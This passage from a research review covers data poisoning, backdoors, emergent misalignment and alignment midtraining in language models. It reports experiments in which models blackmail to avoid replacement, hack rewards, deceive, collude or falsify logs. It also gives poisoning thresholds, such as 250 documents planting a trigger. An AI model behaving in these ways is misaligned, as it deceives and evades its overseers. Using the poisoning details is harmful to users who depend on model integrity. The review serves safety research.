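These late additions are better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the original comparison is. Both models started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the unfiltered model, so differences between pretraining runs can't explain the result. Base-model rates of 67% and 74% are also too high to come from guessing, and the effect extended to the held-out questions.

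The overall share of misaligned documents would have predicted the wrong ranking of the models. These documents made up about 1% of all tokens before post-training for the model that saw them throughout and only 0.09% for the two that saw them late, but the two late models behaved worse. The share within the final stage was not a much better guide. It was 1% for one late model and 50% for the other, but their rates of misbehavior after post-training differed by only about one point.

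The experiment doesn't show whether early exposure or the larger number of documents removed the harm, because the model trained on the documents throughout pretraining was also trained on 11 times as many. Training a model with 0.5 billion tokens of documents spread across pretraining, or one with 5.5 billion tokens at the end, would help separate the two effects.

Adding aligned documents late in training strongly reduced misalignment in the base model, but post-training undid more of that effect than it did when the documents were added throughout. On matched questions, the misalignment rate rose from 1% in the base model to 15% after post-training when the documents were added after midtraining, and from 9% to 13% when they were added throughout. When they were added only during midtraining, it rose from 6% to 24%.

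Minder and colleagues compared timing more cleanly because their early and late models learned to predict exactly the same text, though they used reflections on good values instead of stories about bad AIs. The early model had an advantage on risky choices but not on jailbreaks, where adding the reflections late was enough to improve resistance. The best time to add a document may therefore depend on which behavior a developer wants to change. The reflections also helped less when the post-training answers did not match the character that the reflections had established.

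When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of harmless Python code and multiple-choice questions, misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice caused emergent misalignment in all four main models, and the model trained on aligned documents was no better protected than the others. A low misalignment rate before such fine-tuning therefore didn't predict resistance to it.

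### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues used some of the same documents to train a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and a second on 230,000 about misaligned AI, while a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

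The closest match in the earlier study is the model that saw the documents after midtraining.

| | Tice and colleagues, late documents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of documents | 500 million | About 340 million |
| Share of tokens in that stage | 50% | 100% |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and preference training, with some safety data | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety data |
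| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
| Main tests | Two-choice questions | Two-choice questions, chat and agent tasks |

The studies found effects in the same direction on the two-choice questions. The model with aligned documents did best, followed by the one without documents and then the one with misaligned documents. Compared with the earlier study, the differences were smaller and all three models chose the aligned action much more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

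The chat tests did not show this order. They included a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement, real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to elicit deception, and a check of compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. On most of the tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored similarly. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-document model did better on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs. Neither scored worse than the baseline on any chat test.

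The agent tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks. The model trained on aligned documents did best on two of them, which involved colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst on one that required checking a long document. The three models' average results across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

OpenAI's results therefore limit the earlier finding without contradicting it. They confirm an effect on questions close to the documents but show little sign of it on tests that Tice and colleagues did not run. OpenAI did not test the reversal in the model that saw misaligned documents throughout, because it started from a model that had already finished standard pretraining.

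### Distance, salience and awareness

The best-supported explanation for the tests' different results is that some tests were closer to the training documents than others. OpenAI found the largest gap on the matched questions, a smaller one on the textbook questions and none on average in the agent tasks. Similarly, when Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of classic stories rewritten to include a kind AI, the misalignment rate fell far less than it did with documents about the tested situations. Fiction about bad AIs may also have little effect, though that experiment hasn't been done.

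Too little data is a less likely explanation. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may not be enough, but Hu and colleagues saw most of their effect within 59 million. In the pretraining experiment, most base models came close to their final rates early in midtraining. After 2,000 steps of midtraining, a model with a 1% share of documents had seen only about 84 million tokens of them in that stage. Behavior only loosely related to the documents may take more text to change, but nobody has shown this.

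Distance doesn't explain why misaligned documents raised some chat scores above the baseline. OpenAI suggests the cause is salience. Both sets of documents describe an AI choosing between good and bad conduct, so either might help the model notice such choices and then learn good behavior faster from reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the chat results, where the two sets usually had similar effects, but not the agent results, where neither set beat the baseline on average.

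Drawing a model's attention to a topic could also do harm. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues tested, documents saying that Claude never hacks its rewards still raised the share of responses containing reasoning about how to maximize reward from 0.5% to 2.2%. Some of those documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, which may have drawn the model's attention to reward.

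OpenAI's experiment also lacks a control that would isolate the effect of salience. Its baseline model had no document stage, so extra training on any synthetic prose might have produced the same improvement. Training a fourth model on 340 million tokens of synthetic articles about an unrelated subject would test this.

The improvement could be limited to tests. Many of the documents describe AIs under observation or in safety experiments, and a model that has seen them may be better at recognizing a test and behaving well during it. OpenAI raises this possibility but did not measure it. The clearest gains came on the blackmail scenario and the synthetic moral benchmark, not on the test built from real conversations, which is consistent with test awareness. However, test awareness does not explain why aligned documents helped more than misaligned ones on blackmail. Comparing how often each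 model's reasoning mentions being tested would be an easy first check.

### The same misbehavior in a different frame

Documents about misbehaving AI can also reduce later misalignment if they explain that the misbehavior is limited to a specific context. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens about AIs that give dangerous advice, deceive people or help criminals. The documents said that these AIs misbehave only in a special quarantine mode, marked by an invented word, and behave well otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky advice while telling it that it was in this mode, and tested it without the word.

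The model trained on documents about the mode had a misalignment rate of 17%, averaged over six broad tests. A model with the same fine-tuning and system prompts but none of these documents had a rate of 41%. On requests for advice like those in the fine-tuning data, the rates were 21% and 49%. A count of documents about misbehaving AI would not have predicted that the model trained on them would do better.

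The method is not reliable yet. The benefit did not carry over robustly to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning brought some of the misbehavior back. Asking for harmful advice in the system prompt during fine-tuning, with no special midtraining, worked at least as well. But other researchers have also changed a model's behavior by changing how it interprets misbehavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behavior eliminated the emergent misalignment that reward hacking had caused.

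### How easily later training overrides the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much later training it takes to override midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crews. They midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens describing AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice. In a later test where the policies conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

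The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. This reduced the rate at which the model followed the charter to 13%. In the opposite experiment, the rate at which a model midtrained to minimize cost chose the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the model that had mostly stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it, so an interview would not have revealed the change.

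Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of midtraining even without conflicting examples. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without reasoning. When the model did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This may partly explain why OpenAI's documents had so little effect on agent tasks. But Baines and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in which documents about Claude's constitution improved behavior on unfamiliar agent tests, and the improvement persisted after reinforcement learning.

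The trading world is far simpler than real deception or power-seeking, and most of its results come from a single run. Still, those results may explain why harm persisted in Tice and colleagues' late-document models through more than two million fine-tuning conversations. Few of those conversations dealt with the behaviors in the documents. A much smaller number of examples that directly rejected deception and power-seeking might have removed the harm.

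For forecasting, the fine-tuning data matters at least as much as the number of documents about AI. Baines and colleagues varied the amount of midtraining documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens across three models. Switching the fine-tuning examples from cost-minimizing to charter-following changed behavior more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining did.

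## What share of bad fine-tuning data causes broad misalignment?

Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad answers in one field can make a model misbehave in many others. GPT-4o first misbehaved this way on an ordinary test when 25% of its fine-tuning examples were wrong health answers, or when 75% were insecure code. Neither figure is a safe limit, because two experiments found changes even at 5% bad examples. In one, an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active. In the other, the model gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the bad examples.

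### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 they had preregistered.

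Two control datasets helped isolate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on either dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that the misalignment depends on implied intent, because giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies a malice that writing it for a teacher does not.

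Later experiments weakened the result of the teaching control. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions had a similar classroom framing, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, the teaching version led to more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure code did (1.8% to 5.2%). Still, in the original GPT-4o experiment, the same code caused misalignment or almost none depending on the request, so a filter that inspects only the answers in the training data would mismeasure the harmful share.

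### GPT-4o with different shares of wrong answers

Wang and colleagues found the thresholds of 25% and 75% while asking how much of a dataset a developer must verify to avoid emergent misalignment. They mixed secure with insecure code in one series of datasets, and correct with subtly incorrect health advice in the other. Insecure code caused only mild misalignment even when it made up 75% of the data. The researchers warn that the thresholds are not lower bounds, since deliberate data poisoning has changed models' behavior with much smaller shares in other studies.

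They also examined the models' internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent those activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and researchers guess its meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly. The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features.

To find the features relevant to misalignment, Wang and colleagues measured how much each feature's average activation on the test prompts rose after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered the model along 1,000 of the features with the largest increases, one at a time, and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest activates on speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned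 answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers.

One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad health advice more probable, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but the model also acquires the character's other behaviors.

This feature had already risen at a 5% share of bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems, which scored zero on the same test but was more deceptive on others. The feature may work as an early warning, though the researchers found it by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. A rise in the feature also can't be used to predict how often the model will give a harmful answer.

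### A second sweep with contradictory conclusions

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a similar experiment on GPT-4o, again with 6,000 training examples. It tested five shares of wrong answers in code, finance, health and law. A judge model scored the answers to general questions from 1 (good) to 5 (evil), and the table gives the percentage that scored 4 or 5. The table leaves out health because the paper's health table is a copy of its finance table.

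| Share of wrong answers | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Finance, obvious errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 22.5% |
| Finance, subtle errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 38.9% |
| Law, obvious errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
| Law, subtle errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |

Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about the effects of making 10% to 25% of the fine-tuning data bad. In the abstract, they report that these shares dramatically degrade performance in the trained field but not moral alignment. In the results section, they call both effects insignificant, and in the conclusion they describe a dramatic drop in both performance and safety at 10%.

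The tables clearly support the claim that moral alignment held up, but the effect on performance is harder to judge. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave excellent answers to 89 of 100 finance questions. Models fine-tuned on data with 10%, 25% and 50% obviously wrong answers gave 16, 14 and 17 excellent answers, respectively. Since the number hardly changed between 10% and 50%, the wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop. Fine-tuning may have taught the model a plainer style that the judge rated as good instead of excellent. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers would show whether fine-tuning itself caused the drop, but the "100% correct" point in the paper is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

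Dangerous finance answers are a better measure. The model gave none at shares of 10% and 25%, 10 at 50%, and 51 at 75%. At a 50% share, it gave some dangerous financial advice while its answers to general questions still looked harmless. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) found the same pattern when merging models. As the researchers diluted misaligned models' weights with those of a harmless fine-tune, broad misalignment faded before the narrow bad behavior did.

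The zeros in the table may also be partly due to the sampling method. Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. This method would usually miss a harmful answer that the model gives one time in ten under ordinary sampling.

### Why the threshold moves

The subject of the bad data matters partly because some subjects are closer to the test than others. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and measured how much worse they behaved than the same models trained on secure code. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 did. But the test included questions about human safety and welfare, so a model that had learned only to be careless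 about patients would lose points.

The format of the data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed only the form of the prompts in several bad datasets, keeping the content the same, and this substantially changed how much misalignment they caused. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak effect of their code data partly to how they generated it. They add that models trained on code tend to answer ordinary questions with more code, which the judge doesn't count as misaligned. A threshold of 75% for code therefore doesn't mean that bad code is three times safer than bad health advice.

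When all the training answers were wrong, subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones in Wang and colleagues' models. Part of this gap comes from scoring, because models trained on absurd advice give more absurd answers, which the judge counts as incoherent. Ouyang and colleagues found that in finance and law, subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones when 90% of the training data was bad, but less when 75% was. Correct examples may counteract subtle errors more effectively than obvious ones, though these differences are small and come from a single test.

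Training length can matter as much as the share. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during about 40 steps of training on insecure code, with 128 examples per step. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 and showed no significant misalignment, although all of the roughly 1,000 examples it had seen were bad. Misalignment then grew quickly. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. In training on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no stopping point both avoided it and kept 90% of the performance.

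Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, had a similar effect. At 3% of the default rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its skill at writing insecure code but lost 76.5% of its misalignment. But a finding of "no significant misalignment" after early stopping can also mean that the test was too small to detect it. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts on the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B, it behaved much like the fully trained one.

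The good examples in the mixture also affect the threshold. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code and saw misalignment at 75% insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* reports that when helpful chat answers were used instead, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the usual questions stayed below 0.4% even at 90% insecure code. The test questions are chat questions, so the helpful answers showed the model how to behave in that setting. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding as little as 5% safe data consistently reduced misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B if the safe examples were well chosen. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) argues that bad examples also differ in their influence.

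A rough model shows how these factors combine. Suppose that each bad example pushes the model toward misalignment by *b*, each good one pulls it back by *g*, and misaligned answers appear once the total exceeds *c*. With *N* examples and a bad share *s*, the total is *N*(*sb* − (1 − *s*)*g*), so the threshold is:

s = (g + c/N) / (b + g)

If *b* is 1, *g* is 0.2, *c* is 600 and *N* is 6,000, the threshold is 25%. It rises to 58% if training stops after 1,200 examples, to 33% if the learning rate is halved (which halves *b* and *g*), or to 55% if good examples pull back as hard as bad ones push (*g* = 1). Real examples don't push by a constant amount, and this calculation leaves out the possibility that fine-tuning changes behavior only in certain contexts, but it shows why a single threshold can't apply to every fine-tuning run.

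### A threshold in the score or in the model?

A smooth change in a model can look like a threshold in a test score. In most of these experiments, a judge rates each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30. In the next table, an invented example, the average score falls by the same amount at every step, and individual scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 15.

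| Share of bad examples | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alignment score | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Misalignment rate | 0.003% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 9% | 25% |

A test with 400 answers would probably find no misaligned ones when 20% of the fine-tuning data is bad, and only one or two at 40%. A researcher could easily conclude that misalignment begins around 60%, although the model gets steadily worse from the start as the share of bad data increases.

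Real judges make the problem worse. Nadaf found that the judge used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly measured how often the judge gave one particular score. As an alternative, the study compared the log-probabilities the model gives to a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. This measure can detect a shift long before the model writes a misaligned answer. It can also rise for harmless reasons, and it rose on average after training on the teaching version of the insecure code.

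A single misalignment rate also doesn't show what kind of misbehavior a model has learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models that have the same rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but different profiles of misaligned behavior. Two datasets could therefore have the same threshold on that test but do different kinds of harm.

*Conditional misalignment* provides the clearest evidence that the test creates part of the threshold. It put the same eight questions to the same models, but with a system prompt telling them to write their answers as a Python string. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when insecure code made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%. The misalignment rate had therefore largely levelled off by a 20% share with the coding prompt, but stayed flat near zero without it.

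None of this proves that the model itself changes smoothly. Wang and colleagues report an increase in the toxic persona feature at shares of bad data as low as 5%, and the feature could have jumped sharply at a lower share.

### Shares of 1% to 10%

At a 5% share of insecure code, GPT-4o still gave some misaligned answers under the coding prompt. The same paper also tested a dataset of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of three questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 was less selective, giving some misaligned answers to questions unrelated to fish even at a 10% share.

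When a feature of the prompt marks the bad examples, the model can learn to misbehave only when it sees that feature. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller share of bad examples can then cause more misalignment than a larger one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. The bad examples showed the model gaming a grading criterion under a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade, and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt. When all the examples were bad, the misalignment rate under the passing-grade prompt was 6.7%, about the same as before training. When 20% were bad, it was 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary prompt stayed flat.

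Clarke and colleagues explain this nonmonotonic effect with a simple regression model. If every example is bad, the special prompt always occurs together with the task, so training can link the bad behavior to either. It mostly links the behavior to the task, so little of it appears in unrelated conversations. When good examples of the same task are included, the task no longer predicts the bad behavior and only the special prompt does. When the share of bad examples is very low, there are too few to teach the behavior, and the effect disappears again.

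The effect can be large at shares below 5%, though the evidence comes from a harmless trait. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used obsolete bird names as the "bad" data and the user name Michael as the marker. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 of these examples and 20,000 examples of modern bird names, so the bad share was 2.9%. The model then answered Michael like someone from the 19th century 71.9% of the time, compared with 8.1% after training on the 600 examples alone.

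These cases need a marker that separates bad examples from good ones. Real data often has one, such as when the errors come from a single contractor, topic or file format. Wang and colleagues' mixtures had no obvious marker, because the good and bad answers covered the same kinds of question. That may be why their models showed misalignment on ordinary prompts once the share of bad answers was high enough.

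Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested shares of bad data as low as 1% in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They added bad medical advice to Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions, and checked whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. One bad example per 100 normal ones lowered the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B by 25% relative to the untuned model, and by more than 30% relative to a model fine-tuned on Alpaca alone. Llama-3.1-8B's score dropped by 8%. Deception rates were uneven on a second benchmark, which counts answers that contradict the model's own reasoning.

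| Bad examples per 100 normal ones | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | | 21.1% | 26.0% | 23.5% | 30.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.9% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 26.1% | 26.3% | | |

Hu, Wang and colleagues conclude that Qwen needs only 2% bad data to become clearly more deceptive. The published rates are consistent with a benchmark of 180 scenarios, so the rise from 18.9% to 22.8% would be from 34 deceptive answers to 41, which could easily be chance. The steady rise in Qwen's deception rate as the share of bad data increases to 20% is better evidence, but the Llama results show no clear trend. The drop in honesty at 1% bad data is the most worrying result, but it concerns one behavior in small models. For broad misalignment on ordinary questions, nobody seems to have published tests across a range of shares down to 1% in a model as large as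 GPT-4o.

### Does the order of the data matter?

Good examples can quickly reverse emergent misalignment if the model trains on them after the bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it further on secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer, within 35 steps. They report this as 120 examples, though 35 batches of four would be 140. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

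Bad examples made up about 98% of the data across the two rounds of fine-tuning, yet the model passed the test. In the mixed datasets, a 75% share was enough to make a model fail.

The coding prompt allows a similar comparison. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o trained first on insecure code, which made up about 37% of its fine-tuning examples, and then on 10,000 helpful chats. Its misalignment rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%, which is very low but higher than an untouched model's. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, a 20% share of insecure code produced a rate of 22.3%. The total amount of training may have differed between the two experiments, but probably not by enough to explain a fiftyfold gap.

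Fast realignment may be partly due to superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again. Length could also have contributed when health advice realigned a model trained on code, since the two kinds of answer look so different.

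Good data also helps when it isn't the last data a model trains on. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Correcting a quarter of the bad examples before training lowered the rate to 19.5%, and correcting half lowered it to 14.1%. Deleting the same examples left it between 26.3% and 28.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions achieved much of the same reduction, whether the researchers mixed them into the training data or added them in a short repair stage afterward.

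Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data near the end of training. The evidence supports this, and it is consistent with the pretraining experiments, in which late documents about misaligned AI did more lasting harm than early ones. A direct test would train three copies of a model on the same 6,000 examples, with the bad examples first for one copy, last for another and shuffled throughout for the third, but none of these studies did this.

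## Does the share or the number of bad examples matter?

For a behavior that appears only after a rare trigger, the number of bad examples matters far more than their share. In the largest pretraining experiment, 250 bad documents had about the same effect on models trained on anywhere from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. General behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, is easier to protect by diluting the bad examples, but the protection seems to depend on what the other examples train the model to do.

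### Opposite forecasts for growing datasets

Suppose a web corpus contains 250 bad documents, and a developer enlarges it from 10 million documents to 1 billion without adding more bad ones. Their share falls from 0.0025% to 0.000025%. Their effect on the model should almost disappear if it depends on their share, but stay the same if it depends on their number.

The forecasts also differ when the share stays constant as the corpus grows. This is more typical of ordinary toxic text, because a larger crawl picks up more of it. A corpus 100 times larger then contains 100 times as many bad documents. The model should behave the same if the share matters and worse if the count matters, at least until the effect levels off.

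A filter would also have to meet a much stricter standard if the count mattered. In a corpus with 8.2 million harmful documents, a filter with 95% recall would leave 410,000 of them. Leaving fewer than 250 would take a recall of 99.997%.

### Near-constant counts in pretraining

The best evidence that the number of bad examples matters more than their share comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model produce gibberish instead of normal text. The researchers pretrained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and added 100, 250 or 500 bad documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half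 as much clean data and with twice as much. They ran each setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

At every size, 250 documents planted the backdoor and 100 did not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which gives these shares:

| Model size | Training tokens | Bad tokens as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
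| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If success depended on the share and the smallest model needed 250 documents, the largest would have needed about 5,400. "Near-constant" is still a rough description, because the experiment tested only three counts. The number required could have more than doubled between the smallest and largest models without showing up in the results, but that is still far less than the 22-fold change in the share.

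Larger models also learn more from each example, so model size could have hidden some of the effect of dilution. The runs with half and twice the clean data address this by changing the amount of data but not the model. The backdoor worked about equally well in all of them, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of bad examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of bad examples switched languages about equally often, regardless of the share. Putting many bad examples in the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs several updates to learn the behavior.

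### Ten examples and later fine-tuning experiments

The idea that a handful of examples can undo safety training goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. The percentage of harmful requests that got an answer with the worst possible harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, compared with 91.8% when they used 100 examples. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50% after five updates to the model.

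The ten examples were the entire fine-tuning set, so the harmful share was 100% and these numbers don't show the effect of a small share. In a more useful experiment from the same paper, the researchers kept 100 harmful examples and added examples of refusals.

| Refusals added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of examples | 100% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| Rate of worst-scoring answers | 91.8% | 72.1% | 26.4% | 23.0% |

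The rate fell by three quarters even though the number of harmful examples stayed the same. The number alone therefore isn't enough to predict how much a model's general tendency to refuse will weaken.

Souly and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many bad examples the backdoor needed. They fitted this formula to the attack success rate:

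Success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of bad ones. According to the formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 bad examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so the required share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit their data as well, but any such formula would have to barely change with n.

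The learning rate mattered more than the dataset size. In a similar experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of bad examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

Their design explains much of the contrast with the refusal experiment. They always included as many refusals of harmful requests as bad examples, so only the harmless instruction data grew. That data contained no harmful requests, and the model learned nothing from it about how to answer them.

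Two later studies suggest that adding unrelated data does little to dilute the effect of bad examples, even when there is no trigger. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless requests that the models tended to refuse because of their wording, each paired with a normal, helpful answer. This made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. In a dataset fixed at 1,000 examples, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 94% as the share of these examples rose from 10% to 100%, with most of the increase above a 70% share. But when the researchers kept all 1,000 of these examples and added up to 2,000 examples of dialogue summaries or school mathematics, the rate stayed at 79% or more in all but one mixture, even though the share fell to as low as a third.

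That test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so it overstates the harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge model's harmfulness score fell from 2.47 to between 1.53 and 2.43 in the diluted mixtures. So the unrelated data helped somewhat, but much less than one would expect from the share alone.

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) increased a fine-tuning dataset from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, apparently with the same harmful share. The percentage of harmful answers rose from 16.2% to 63.2%. If only the share mattered, that percentage should have stayed about the same. Larger datasets also mean more training steps, though, which may explain part of the increase.

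### Are larger models more susceptible?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were bad. One set of bad examples answered harmful requests, one criticized a politician, and one planted a backdoor in computer code.

Larger models learned more of the bad behavior. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The trend was also significant for political bias but not for the code backdoor. Among the Gemma 2 models, however, larger versions were less susceptible than smaller ones. This may be because the smallest was unusually vulnerable, not because the larger ones were unusually robust. Every dataset had the same size, so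 the experiment can't separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of their number.

The size trend matters for forecasting because bigger models usually train on more data, which dilutes a fixed number of bad examples. If bigger models also learn faster from each bad example, that could offset some of the dilution and keep the number needed to change behavior roughly constant. Bowen and colleagues found no consistent sign that the trend weakens at lower shares, but they didn't test any share below 0.5%.

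General damage from corrupted pretraining data may follow a different pattern. Halder and colleagues fitted this damage with a power law, *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted share, and both *C* and *a* rose with model size. These changes have opposite effects at small shares. If *C* doubled and *a* rose from 1 to 1.2, for example, the larger model would be damaged more than the smaller one at shares above 3% and less at shares below that.

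### Competition from ordinary examples

These results are consistent if bad examples are offset mainly by good examples of how to behave in the same situation. Ordinary text almost never contains a rare trigger, so adding more of it doesn't weaken the backdoor. But many ordinary examples involve a general disposition, and their number grows with the dataset, so a fixed number of bad examples would have less effect on that disposition.

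A simple formula shows how this could produce both patterns:

Rate of bad behavior = b / (b + g + k)

Here b is the number of bad examples, g is the number of good examples that apply to the same situation, and k measures how strongly the model's earlier behavior resists change. The next table uses invented numbers, with b fixed at 250 documents and k at 100. No good document contains the trigger, but one in a thousand contradicts the general disposition.

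| Documents in the corpus | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior after a rare trigger | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| General disposition | 19% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

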